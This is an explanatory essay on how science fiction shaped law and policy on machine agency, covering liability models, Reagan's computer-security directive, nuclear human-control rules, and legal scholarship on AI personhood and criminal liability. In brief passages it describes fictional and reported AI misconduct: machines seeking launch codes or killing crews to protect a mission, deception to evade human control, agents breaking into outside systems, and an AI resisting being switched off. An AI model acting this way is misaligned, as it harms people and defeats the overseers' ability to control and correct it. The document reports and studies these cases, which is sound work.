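# How Science Fiction Shaped Law and Policy on Machine Agency

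## The stories, the legal concepts and how to test for influence

Science fiction has given lawmakers, litigants and legal scholars much of their vocabulary for machines that act on their own. Since the 1970s, people in the United States, Europe, Russia and East Asia have invoked fictional robots, androids and computers in bills, lawsuits, parliamentary resolutions and arms talks. They faced practical questions about who pays when a robot hurts someone, whether a program can count as an inventor, and whether a computer may decide a lawsuit or pick a target. These questions concern machine agency, which is a machine's capacity to choose and carry out actions without step-by-step human direction, and the legal standing of those actions. A fictional frame is a character, plot or rule from fiction that someone uses to describe a real technology or legal problem.

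Rosborough argues in *Science Fiction and AI* that officials turn to imagined futures because they lack facts. They have to give reasons for a policy, but they often have no measurements of a new technology to reason from. Most of these futures come from a handful of stories.

### The source stories

Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818) is the oldest of the modern stories. Victor Frankenstein, a student of science, makes a living creature, recoils from it and leaves it to fend for itself. The creature meets hatred wherever it goes and takes revenge on Victor by killing people close to him. A lawyer can read this as a story about a dangerous thing that got loose or about a maker who abandoned what he made.

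The Golem comes from Jewish legend. In the best-known version, set in sixteenth-century Prague, Rabbi Judah Loew shapes a man out of clay and brings it to life with a holy name to protect the Jewish community. In many tellings the Golem turns violent, and the rabbi returns it to clay by removing the name. Unlike Victor, the rabbi stays with his creation and has a way to deactivate it.

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.* (1920), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, whose title stands for "Rossum's Universal Robots". Čapek credited the word to his brother Josef, and its root is a Czech word for hard labour. The Rossum company makes its robots out of artificial flesh, not metal, and sells them to factories and armies worldwide. Human births dwindle, and the robots revolt and kill everyone except one clerk. At the end the clerk finds two robots who care for each other and calls them Adam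 and Eve. *The Future's Already Here* (Edwards, Schafer and Harbinja, 2020) points out that a 2017 European Parliament resolution on robotics opens by naming Frankenstein's monster, the Golem and Čapek's robot, which is unusual for a legal document.

Isaac Asimov, an American writer who also taught biochemistry, wrote against this pattern. He regarded a robot as an artefact like any other, and remarked that people make artefacts safer to use by giving knives hilts and stairs banisters. He therefore gave his robots safety rules in their "positronic" brains. These Three Laws first appeared in his short story "Runaround", in the March 1942 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect its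 own existence unless this conflicts with the first two. In novels of the 1980s, Asimov added a Zeroth Law above these, which forbids a robot to harm humanity as a whole or let humanity come to harm. Since it outranks the First Law, it seems to permit a robot to hurt one person for the good of everybody else.

The plot of "Runaround" is relevant to anyone considering copying the Laws into a statute. Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to keep their life support running, and they send a robot called Speedy to fetch it from a pool. When he does not come back, they find him running in a wide circle around the pool and babbling as if drunk. As written, the Second Law always overrides the Third, so Speedy should obey the order. In his brain, however, each Law acts as a pressure whose strength can vary. The manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law because Speedy was expensive,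 and the engineers had given their order casually, which made the Second Law weak. The pool is dangerous, so the Third Law pushes Speedy back harder as he gets closer, and he circles at the distance where that push equals the pull of the order. The engineers try to move him by placing a harmful acid in his path, but he settles on a different route. Finally, Powell walks out into the deadly heat, and the First Law, which is stronger than the other two, makes Speedy rescue him.

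De Cooman and Petit (2023), in *Asimov for Lawmakers*, stress that Asimov chose a failure for the Laws' first appearance, and the Laws fail in other stories too. In "Little Lost Robot", robots keep dragging scientists out of radiation that is harmless in short doses, and wreck themselves in the process. The company removes the words about inaction from some robots' First Law, and when an angry scientist tells one of these robots to go lose itself, it hides among sixty-two normal ones. In the novel *The Naked Sun*, one robot pours poison into a glass on orders and a second hands the glass to their master. Neither knows enough to recognize the killing. Asimov then reworded the First Law to cover only harm the robot is aware of.

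The legal theorist Hans Kelsen distinguished laws of nature, which describe what happens, from legal rules, which prescribe what ought to happen and which people can break. Asimov's robots cannot choose to break the Three Laws. De Cooman and Petit therefore class the Laws with computer code, which executes itself, and warn lawmakers not to be misled by the word "law". The Laws also contain nothing on courts, ownership or compensation, all of which an injured person needs.

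### Five ways for the law to treat a machine

Suppose a grocer delivers orders by robot. The robot's manufacturer runs its navigation service and updates its software. The robot reverses without warning and knocks down a passer-by, who breaks a hip.

Something similar happened in Arizona. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) reports that Trudy Perez, a parking attendant at Arizona State University, sued Starship Technologies over a collision in September 2023, when she was 73. Her complaint alleges that a six-wheeled food-delivery robot crossed in front of her and backed into her leg as she tried to walk behind it. According to a police report quoted in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered Promo Codes to Apologize*, the robot then began to drive off, reversed again and headed towards her while she lay on the ground.

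The law can treat such a machine in five main ways: as a tool, as a product, as a dangerous thing under strict liability, as the agent of a principal, or as a legal person. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent panel set up by the European Commission, weighed all five in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019).

If the robot is a tool, the person who uses it pays only if that person was at fault. The grocer has to choose a suitable machine, watch over it and maintain it. In one of the panel's examples, a retailer fails in that duty by continuing to fly delivery drones through a forecast storm. The passer-by must prove a similar lapse, and she gets nothing if the grocer did everything properly. Arizona law makes her task a little easier by requiring a human agent who monitors the device and can take control of it.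 Perez sued an unnamed remote operator as well as the company, alleging that this person either failed to step in or steered the robot into her.

A second route treats the robot as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defect, even if it was not careless. The passer-by still has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her fall, which is hard with software that few outsiders can inspect and that changes after the sale. The Expert Group wanted producers to answer for defects that arise later, for as long as they control the updates, and wanted courts to shift the burden of proof where proving a defect would be disproportionately difficult or costly. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) has since rewritten the EU's rules and extended the idea of a product to software. It will govern products that come onto the market after 8 December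 2026, a date that the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* moved forward by one day. In a study for the European Parliament, summarised in CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*, Andrea Bertolini judged the current rules, including the new directive, inadequate for such complex, opaque and autonomous systems.

Strict liability is a duty to compensate for harm whether or not anyone was at fault. Many European countries already apply it to motor vehicles. Under this rule, the passer-by would have to prove only that the operation of the robot injured her, and the grocer could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Expert Group reserved strict liability for technology that typically threatens serious harm, chiefly things of some weight and speed that move among the public, and did not think novelty alone justified it.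 It named delivery robots as candidates, but a surgical robot in an operating theatre would normally not qualify. The Expert Group placed the duty on the "operator", meaning whoever controls the risk of the activity and benefits from it. The example has two operators, because the grocer decides when and where the robot goes and the manufacturer shapes how it behaves. The one with more control over the risk should pay.

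The fourth option borrows from the law of employment and agency. A principal is someone who acts through another, such as a grocer who uses a courier. If a human courier carelessly knocks a woman down, the grocer generally has to compensate her. The Expert Group argued that replacing the courier with a machine should not free the grocer from liability. But this rule, called vicarious liability, usually requires that the helper misbehaved, and it is not obvious what misbehaviour means for a robot. The panel discussed this at length without settling it, though it favoured holding machines to the human standard until they do better than people, then comparing them with other machines on the market. By the human standard, a courier who walks backwards into someone without looking has plainly been careless, so the passer-by would probably win.

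Finally, the law could make the robot a legal person, able to hold rights and duties, own property and be sued in its own name. Companies already have that status without having all the rights of human beings, so the idea has a precedent. But the robot could pay damages only if somebody had funded or insured it. If the fund were too small, the passer-by would sue the grocer anyway. If it were large enough to match what existing law would give her, the robot's personhood would be a formality. On this reasoning the Expert Group found legal personality unnecessary for the purposes of liability, though it took no position on whether an AI might one day sit on a company's board.

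Legal personhood is broader than labels such as "pedestrian". Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021) described American lawmakers giving delivery robots this status, and quoted a concern that legislators had not yet thought through who is liable when one falls over. The label lets a robot use the pavement but not hold a bank account, as a legal person can.

Product liability and strict liability deal with damage, so they do not settle whether a contract exists. Suppose the grocer's software orders spare wheels for the robot at ten times the normal price. If the law treats the software as a tool, the order is the grocer's own, much as if he had typed it. If the law treats it like a human agent, the grocer is bound when the purchase was within the authority he had given, but a supplier who could see that something was wrong may be unable to enforce the order. If the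 law treats it as a person, the software itself owes the price, and the supplier's chance of being paid depends on what the software owns.

### Five uses of fiction, and the proof of each

A likeness between a story and a rule is weak evidence that one led to the other. A statute requiring that machines not injure people resembles Asimov's First Law, but engineers and safety inspectors wanted that long before he published the law in 1942, so the statute need not have come from fiction. Influence on the people who draft laws is also separate from influence on the public. One survey experiment, which Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young described for Good Authority, found that the phrase "killer robots" did not change public opinion.

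Fiction is ornamental when an author cites it and nothing follows from it. A citation proves only that the drafters had the story in mind. The test for influence is whether any operative clause would have to change if the reference were removed. *Four tales of sci-fi and information law* (Helberger, Poort and Makhortykh, 2020) mentions a 2017 report on the ethics of robotics by a UNESCO commission, which has a section on the history of robots full of references to Shelley, Čapek and Asimov. Such a section is ornamental unless some recommendation depends on it.

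A counterexample is a story that an author cites as something the law should not rely on. To show influence of this kind, the author must give a reason for rejecting the story, and the rule must differ because of it. De Cooman and Petit use the Three Laws this way when they argue that safety features in a machine cannot replace legislation.

In a template, the drafters copy the fiction into a rule. The best evidence is matching wording, particularly in details that nobody would arrive at independently, such as three duties in Asimov's order with his exceptions. For example, De Cooman and Petit report that in 2020 a French member of parliament introduced a bill to write the Three Laws into the preamble of the constitution. Where the wording matches less closely, a drafter's testimony can provide further evidence, although people remember their sources selectively and may be more likely to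 mention a famous novel than a committee paper.

A story is a trigger when it prompts officials to act. Showing this requires a dated sequence of events, such as a screening, a question to staff and then an order, and preferably a memo or a participant's account that connects them. Dates alone can mislead because officials may already have been working on the issue.

The last use is dismissal, in which someone rejects a concern or proposal by calling it "science fiction", without referring to a particular story. The speaker's recorded words show that the label was used, and the reasons given with it show how much the rejection depended on it. Helberger and her co-authors wondered where lawmaking ended and science fiction began in the European Parliament's ideas about robot personhood. The Expert Group rejected the same idea by asking where the robot's money would come from, an argument that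 holds up whether or not the idea sounds like science fiction.

### Clarifying and distorting

Whether fiction had an influence and whether that influence did any good are separate questions. The second does not apply to fiction used as an ornament, because it had no effect. In the other uses, a frame clarified the issue if it directed lawmakers to a problem that proved real or to a workable rule. It distorted the issue if it directed them to machines that did not exist, left out machines that did, or misplaced responsibility.

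De Cooman and Petit call the first kind of distortion the "flying car fallacy", in which lawmakers take their technical facts from films and regulate what nobody can build. As a remedy, they propose a test of closeness to science, drawn from Asimov's essays. It classes robots, computers and cloning as close to science, and telepathy, time travel and galactic empires as far from it. They admit that the test errs in both directions. Asimov, relying on the science of his day, covered Venus with an ocean. Because the test depends on current science, their own use of it has also aged. In 2023 they advised lawmakers who worried about artificial general intelligence to think twice, because a robot revolt was "not for tomorrow".

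Fiction's influence is harder to spot when it leads lawmakers to leave something out. Čapek's and Asimov's robots have bodies, but a program that orders wheels, scores loan applications or trades shares does not, and a statute written with walking machines in mind may not cover it at all.

Stories in which the machine is the villain lead legislators to hold the wrong party responsible. In *R.U.R.* the robots are the enemy and the company's managers die as victims, so a legislator who applies that plot to the case on the grocer's pavement will look for a guilty robot. Asimov's rules don't help either. If the robot's sensors never registered the woman behind it, it did not know that it was doing harm, and under the reworded First Law it did nothing wrong. She still has a broken hip, and the rules identify nobody who should compensate her. *Frankenstein*, read as the story of a maker who abandoned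 his creation, would have pointed the legislator to the manufacturer.

The same frame can clarify one point and distort another, and a film with an impossible plot may still lead an official to ask a good question. The effects can also take a long time to show. Rosborough compares this with copyright, which some lawyers justify with a tale of overgrazed common land and others with the idea, from Kant and Hegel, that a work extends its author's personality. The two accounts support different laws, and lawyers still disagree about how far protection should reach. He advises lawmakers who borrow a story for AI to get it right and to borrow more than one.

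## WarGames, Mission: Impossible and two American presidents

President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Its hero, a Seattle schoolboy named David Lightman, has his computer dial telephone numbers in search of unreleased video games. He unknowingly reaches a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, and picks a game called "Global Thermonuclear War". The Air Force has put this computer in control of its missiles because too many officers refused to turn their launch keys in a drill. The computer does not distinguish the game from a war. It fills NORAD's screens with Soviet missiles that do not exist, and when the generals hold their fire it starts working out the launch codes itself. David has it play noughts and crosses against itself, and every game ends in a draw. Purdue cyberTAP's *War Games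 and Grim Warnings* describes the ending, in which the machine runs through every possible nuclear war, finds no winner and calls off the launch.

Viewers could take two different warnings from this plot. The film critic Roger Ebert, in a review quoted in *Computer Chronicles Revisited, Part 7*, thought it was about overconfident machines, one of which would sooner or later blow everybody up. The War Zone's *War Games, the Film That Inspired Reagan to Take Cybersecurity Seriously* describes it as, at its core, a film about hacking and the weakness of networks. American law addressed hacking but for decades did not address the danger from the machines themselves.

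### Reagan's question

*'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, by the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), gives the fullest account of what Reagan did next, drawing on interviews with participants and papers in the Reagan Library. The Wednesday after the screening, Reagan met his national security advisers and sixteen members of Congress to discuss arms talks. He put down his index cards, retold the plot at length and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey returned a week later and told Reagan that the problem was much worse than he thought. A series of memos and studies followed, and fifteen months later Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), on the security of government telecommunications and computers.

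Reagan's question could have been about the film's break-in or about its computer that could launch missiles. Vessey gave it to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and reasoned that others could do the same to the United States. His answer was therefore about break-ins, and nobody seems to have sent the president one about computers that launch missiles.

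In 1967, sixteen years before the film, Willis Ware had warned that anyone with the right skills could get into a computer network that outsiders could reach. Ware was an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and had helped design software for the real NORAD computer. When Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes were writing the screenplay, they asked him whether a boy could really dial into NORAD. He told them that some officers left a line open so that they could work from home at weekends. Ware was also an old friend of Latham's, but his concern had not reached the president until the film came out.

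The CIA's files contain an early draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). Its routing sheet shows that a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August 1983, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from a draft by the NSA. A CIA official noted on the sheet that adding computers significantly changed the old directive's scope, and that the NSA's role in it was controversial. The timing and the addition of computers both fit Kaplan's account, but neither the draft nor the sheet mentions the film. The officials were revising an existing policy and might have added computers without Reagan's question, though perhaps later.

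On 17 September 1984, Reagan signed the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). Its warning about interception and "unauthorized electronic access" is nearly unchanged from the draft a year earlier. Reagan set up a steering group of Cabinet members, made the Secretary of Defense responsible for carrying out the policy, and made the director of the NSA "national manager", with power to approve security standards and look for weaknesses in government systems. Kaplan writes that this put the NSA in charge of securing every server in the country, including those of businesses and private individuals. But under the directive, the government was only to encourage, advise and, where appropriate, assist private owners. Nothing in the released text concerns computers that make decisions. The film explains when the subject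 reached the president, but the directive's content came from Ware's circle and the NSA.

Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat in the House of Representatives, objected to a classified directive that gave a spy agency so much responsibility at home, and sponsored the Computer Security Act of 1987, which overrode it. The law gave the National Bureau of Standards the job of setting standards for the government's unclassified civilian systems. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had found in its 1987 report *The Computer Security Act of 1987* that the directive already addressed much of the bill's purpose, so the quarrel was mostly over who should be in charge.

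### The film in Congress

Members of Congress had begun working on computer crime well before the film. Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a federal bill in 1977, and the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) is the record of a September 1982 hearing on a similar bill. The subject became famous in the summer of 1983, when *WarGames* was in cinemas and newspapers reported on the 414s, a group of young people from Milwaukee, named after the local area code, who had broken into computers across the country. By the end of the year House members had introduced six computer crime bills, according to *Attacks on computers*, a summary from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The film and the break-ins came so close together that nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

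One hearing that year opened with a clip from the film. Now I Know's *How Matthew Broderick Helped Shape American Computer Law* quotes a Slate account that identifies the clip as the scene where David gets into his school's computer to change a grade, which is in the half of the film about the intruder. Representative Dan Glickman remarked that he was told it was quite realistic.

Glickman chaired a subcommittee that heard a member of the 414s and, a few weeks later, Willis Ware. Its report, the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), corrected the impression the film had left. The members found that the press concentrated on hackers, while the greatest threat came from staff with authorized access. They recommended a national commission, better training and clearer leadership from the administration. GAO's testimony a year later,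 *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), judged the directive to be in line with the main thrust of these recommendations.

A different committee, the House Judiciary Committee, wrote the criminal law. Its 1984 report on the bill includes a statement from a representative of Telenet, a data network company, who called *WarGames* "a realistic representation" of how a personal computer could dial and enter other systems. The statement uses the film to illustrate a technique, and no clause of the statute depends on the film. Now I Know therefore overstates the film's influence when it concludes that Congress more or less based its law on it. Prosecutors also had their own reasons for wanting a law. In October 1983 a Justice Department official told senators that prosecutors were trying to fit "the square peg of computer fraud" into the round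 hole of theft or embezzlement.

The 1984 act made it a felony to obtain classified information by entering a computer without authorization. Entering a government computer without authorization, or obtaining financial records or credit histories that way, became a misdemeanour. Congress extended the law in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which added offences for fraud, damage to data and trafficking in passwords. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on that act, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986), never mentions *WarGames*. It relies instead on the case of the 414s, who got into the radiation treatment records of 6,000 patients at a New York cancer hospital and could have altered them. This is why the damage offence covers tampering with medical records even when nobody loses money. The senators did want to "deflate the myth" that computer crimes were glamorous, harmless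 pranks. Whether the film fed this myth is debatable. *WarGames and the Refamiliarization of the Hacker* notes that scholars disagree about whether the film's portrayal of the hacker is troubling or light-hearted.

The 1986 act punishes a person who "intentionally" enters a government computer without authorization, and the Senate committee explained that the entry must be the person's conscious objective. It wanted to spare people who stumble into a system by mistake, as long as they leave at once. In the film, David was looking for a games company's computer and broke into NORAD's, so his case would depend on whether intending to break into somebody's computer is enough. Neither the officials who gave a machine control of the missiles nor the scientist who left a secret password in its program would face charges under the act. The act also doesn't fit a program that chooses its own targets,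 as AI agents did when they broke into outside systems in 2026, because the act's offences depend on what a person intended.

The law departed from Glickman's findings in one respect, for reasons unrelated to Hollywood. His subcommittee had named insiders as the greater threat, but the 1986 trespass offence does not cover federal employees who look at files they should not see in their own department. Senators Charles Mathias and Patrick Leahy feared that the 1984 wording would deter officials from releasing information that the public had a right to see, and their committee preferred to leave minor snooping to workplace discipline.

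### The missiles

The danger Congress did not address was real. On 9 November 1979, software simulating a Soviet attack fed into NORAD's live warning system, and the screens showed a massive strike. Fighter aircraft took off before officers established that the attack was false. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar set off more false alarms. NORAD made technical fixes and moved its testing to a separate site, but no statute followed, even after WarGames showed millions of people much the same failure.

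American policy documents on the subject came decades later. The Pentagon's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* commits the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons or to stop using them. In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill, which Congress did not pass, would have barred federal money for any autonomous system that launches a nuclear weapon, or picks targets for one, without meaningful human control. It did not cover conventional autonomous weapons. The sponsors presented it as a way to turn the Pentagon's policy into law, and they also had a 2021 recommendation from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress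 had created. The policy and the recommendation are enough to explain the bill without the influence of any film.

In October 2024 the White House issued rules on AI in national security that forbid agencies from using it to remove the human from these nuclear decisions. In November President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The annual defence act that Biden signed in December states, as American policy, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. This statement of policy has less force than the ban in the 2023 bill because it attaches no penalty and cuts off no money.

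The 2023 bill would have stopped the computer in *WarGames* at the end of the film, when it hunts for the launch codes. It would have done less about the earlier scenes in which screens show a false attack and human generals come close to ordering a real one. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, people likewise controlled the weapons but relied on computers for information about an attack. The word "informing" in the 2022 review covers this problem, though a human who has to act within minutes may be unable to check what the screen shows.

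### Biden and the Entity

In 2023 another president, Joe Biden, watched a film at Camp David about a dangerous computer. The villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* is the Entity, a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes by making the crew see an enemy vessel that is not there. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, watched it with Biden. On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, Fortune (2023) published Reed's comment that if the president had not already been concerned, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Two days later another Fortune article said the film had helped inspire the order. Reed's comment did not go that far, and it implied that Biden might well have been worried already.

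The chronology supports the weaker version. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Reed, describes him as already in charge of AI strategy in the spring of 2023, when he invited Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and two of Harris's colleagues to the White House. The film reached American cinemas on 12 July. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by seven AI companies and disclosed that it was developing an executive order. Press reports say only that the screening took place on "one weekend", so it could have come before or after that announcement. Fortune counted two meetings on AI by Biden's science advisers and two by the Cabinet, as well as several gatherings with executives and campaigners. The last review in the Oval Office lasted seventy minutes instead of the planned thirty.

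Most of the order has no counterpart in the film. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) lists privacy, civil rights, consumers, workers and competition among its aims, alongside safety and security. The part closest to the Entity is the definition of the most powerful models, whose developers had to report their safety tests to the government. It included models that could evade "human control or oversight" by deception. But the July commitments already included testing whether models could copy themselves, a worry that AI safety researchers had raised for years. Reed also mentioned that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had heard cloned voices. Those demonstrations are more likely than the film to have shaped a clause, since the order told the Commerce Department to develop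 guidance on labelling AI-generated content.

Reagan's question led to an assignment, a reply from a general and a working group whose papers survive. Nobody has reported that Biden asked his staff anything after watching the Mission: Impossible film, or that anyone changed a draft of the order because of it. On the evidence so far, the film was incidental to the order.

The order did lead indirectly to rules on nuclear decisions, the subject that Reagan's officials had left alone. One of its sections required White House staff to prepare a memorandum on AI in national security, and the rules accompanied that memorandum in October 2024. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

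## Robot laws and robot persons in legal scholarship

Legal scholars began writing about robots as criminals and as holders of rights decades before any court had to decide such a case. Many of them borrowed characters from novels and films and used them as hypothetical cases. Other scholars read the same stories, chiefly Asimov's, as a lesson in how not to regulate machines.

### Borrowed legal categories

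Christopher Stone, an American law professor, touched on the subject in 1972, in a footnote to an essay on whether trees should have standing to sue. Lehman-Wilzig (1981), a political scientist in Israel, devoted a whole article to it, *Frankenstein unbound. Towards a legal definition of artificial intelligence*. He argued that computing had made possible the old fantasy of a creature that turns on its creator. He sorted the harm that AI might do into four categories, with examples from both computer research and science fiction. He then considered which existing legal categories might fit such machines: products, dangerous animals, slaves, people of diminished capacity, children, agents and finally persons.

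*Frankenstein* adds little here, since every item on that list would stand without it. But Lehman-Wilzig's emphasis on crimes by "humanoid" machines probably owes more to the stories than to the computers of 1981. In a later lecture, Lehman-Wilzig (2007) pointed out that ancient societies knew that the people they denied rights to had the same bodies as everyone else, but thought those people intellectually or morally inferior. If rights never depended on the body, a machine's lack of flesh doesn't settle whether it can have them.

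Some early writers thought that courts had already begun to favour machines. *The Legal Rights of Robots* finds "pro-robot precedent" in American lawsuits over plane crashes. In a 1975 case, the court held that a pilot's failure to use the autopilot on landing could be evidence of carelessness. In a 1981 case, another court inferred negligence from a pilot's switch to manual control in a crisis. But both courts were judging the pilot, and their rulings no more imply rights for the autopilot than finding a captain negligent for ignoring a compass would imply rights for the compass. Even so, court administrators took some interest in the idea. McNally and Inayatullah, in *Technology, Culture and Law in the 21st Century*, wrote about robot rights against the background of the Hawaii Judiciary's research programme on the future, which looked for issues that decision makers had not yet noticed.

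### Solum's trustee

Lawrence Solum, a professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, wanted to move the philosophers' debate over thinking machines into a courtroom, where the answer would have practical consequences. The debate centred on two thought experiments. Alan Turing had proposed that a machine counts as intelligent if a questioner, communicating only by teletype, cannot tell it from a human being. John Searle replied by imagining a man locked in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook written in English so well that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. The man does not understand Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program does not understand language either.

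*Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (Solum, 1992) first asks whether an AI could be a trustee, someone who holds and manages property for the benefit of others. Solum imagines three stages. At first, a program invests the money, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax return, while a human trustee makes the important decisions. Later, the program invests better than people do, so people who set up trusts order the trustee to follow its advice, and one human signs the papers for thousands of trusts. Finally, someone who wants to avoid a human trustee's fee, or who fears embezzlement, names the program itself as trustee.

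American law lets companies and governments be trustees, so a trustee need not be human, although they act through humans. For Solum, the question was whether the program could do the job. A critic might object that it could not be responsible, because it has no money to pay for its mistakes and cannot go to prison. Solum answered that it could insure itself against carelessness, perhaps more cheaply than a person could. Insurance may not cover deliberate theft, but if punishment is meant to deter, a program that cannot steal does not need to be punished. He admitted that the answer is less clear if punishment is meant to give offenders what they deserve or to educate the public.

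The other objection is that a trustee needs judgment. Solum took an example from a standard legal reference work, in which a will orders the trustee to buy bonds of the Imperial Russian government and a revolution makes them worthless. A court would tell a human trustee to stop, but Solum imagined the program continuing to buy the bonds as their price fell. A trustee also has to be fair to beneficiaries whose interests conflict. For example, a widow who receives the income for life may suddenly need more money, when paying her would slow the growth of the capital that a nephew gets after her death. When somebody sues the trust, the trustee must decide whether to settle and must notice if the lawyers are running up the bill. Solum remarked that human trustees often do this badly.

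The trust document could avoid some of these problems by having a human take over whenever trouble arises. Solum did not think this would make the human the real trustee all along. Suppose a friend agrees to look after a simple trust and to step aside for a lawyer if anyone sues. If nobody ever does, it would be odd to say that some unnamed lawyer had been the trustee. But the law has no separate category of trustee for simple trusts, so anyone allowed to run the simplest may also run the most complicated. Solum therefore concluded that, under the present rules, the law should not accept an AI as a trustee until it could cope with new situations, judge fairly and make a client's decisions in a lawsuit. He also considered a limited category for machines, on condition that they never left a trust stranded. Neither approach depended on whether the machine had an inner life, and his argument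 did not rely on fiction.

### A machine that sues for its freedom

In Solum's second case, an AI sues its owner under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. People might give machines some rights for human benefit, such as free speech because listeners would gain from the information. Solum set those reasons aside and asked whether an AI should have constitutional rights for its own sake.

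The owner may argue that only human beings can hold such rights. Companies hold some of them, but Solum conceded that this proves little, because a company's rights may only stand in for those of its shareholders. He replied that our idea of a person formed when humans were the only candidates, and might change if people dealt every day with machines that behaved like persons. He had no decisive answer to an opponent who simply insists that morality covers only humans, though he compared this position to that of American slave owners.

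A more common argument has three steps:

1. Some quality is essential to being a person.
2. No computer can have that quality.
3. A computer that behaves as if it had the quality is only simulating it.

Solum considered six qualities that a machine might be said to lack. He ruled out souls and interests as grounds for a legal decision, because citizens disagree too deeply about religion and about what makes a life good. He pointed out that human actions have causes too, and suggested that an action is free when conscious reasoning causes it, which could be true of a machine's actions.

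That left consciousness, feelings and "intentionality", the philosophers' word for thoughts being about something. Solum imagined the trial, with the AI testifying that it is conscious and the owner's lawyer calling it a zombie that only acts conscious. The AI's lawyer replies that nobody can observe another person's consciousness either. Solum expected jurors to rely on their experience of such machines outside the courtroom and to have little patience with Searle's Chinese Room. He noted that although nobody can ride a simulated wave, a program that simulates a trustee can do a trustee's work. But he accepted that behaviour is not conclusive. If science had explained consciousness and showed that a particular machine merely imitated the symptoms, the machine would probably lose its case.

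The owner's last argument is that people own what they make, as the philosopher John Locke held. Solum answered that parents make children and don't own them. Locke had avoided this difficulty by saying that God makes children, but most people would reject the idea of owning children even if parents made them entirely by themselves. The claim to property therefore depends on whether the AI is a person, so it cannot settle that question.

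Solum placed three passages from fiction between the parts of his essay, though his argument does not depend on them. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, a computer called Mike becomes conscious after its owners connect enough hardware to it. In Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL pleads with an astronaut who is removing its mind piece by piece. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, an AI has Swiss citizenship while a company owns its software and the mainframe it runs on, which is close to the problem in the lawsuit Solum imagines.

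For readers who cannot imagine that steel and silicon could feel, Solum offered the examples of Mike, HAL and the second Terminator, whose feelings audiences readily accept. This shows that the idea of a machine with feelings makes sense, but not that anyone could build one. Solum also used *Terminator 2* to illustrate an argument against giving AIs rights, the fear that they would use them to take over. He called this argument "paranoid" and the danger remote, and added that if the danger were real, the solution would be not to create AIs at all. But companies might create them anyway, and an AI that had won its freedom would be harder for its former owner to switch off.

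Solum quoted the inventor Raymond Kurzweil's estimate that a machine would pass Turing's test between 2020 and 2070. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a five-minute version of the test, and judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to adopt a persona, as the human 73 percent of the time. Science still has no well-confirmed theory of consciousness, so a court that followed Solum would have the behavioral evidence he asked for but not the scientific evidence.

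### Hallevy's three models of criminal liability

Solum had wondered what could count as punishing a program. Gabriel Hallevy, a law professor at Ono Academic College in Israel, tried to answer that question in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), subtitled "from Science Fiction to Legal Social Control". A crime usually requires a forbidden act and a guilty mind, and Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis* presents Hallevy's three models as ways to find both when a machine carries out the act.

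In the first model, perpetration via another, the machine is innocent, like a small child whom an adult sends to steal, and the programmer or user who made it commit the crime is guilty. The second model, natural-probable-consequence liability, applies when nobody intended the crime but the programmer or user should have foreseen it. Hallevy's example is an autopilot with orders to protect its mission. When the human pilot tries to turn back because of a storm, the autopilot treats him as a threat and kills him, much as HAL kills its crew.

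The third model, direct liability, makes the machine itself guilty. Hallevy reasoned that criminal law requires only the elements in its own definitions. In his account, a robot acts when it moves its arm. Knowing something means taking in facts and processing them, which a machine with sensors does. Intending something means aiming at it, and programs pursue goals. Companies can commit crimes without having human minds, so a machine that meets the definitions can too. A court could delete the machine instead of executing it, switch it off for a period instead of imprisoning it, or order community service instead of a fine.

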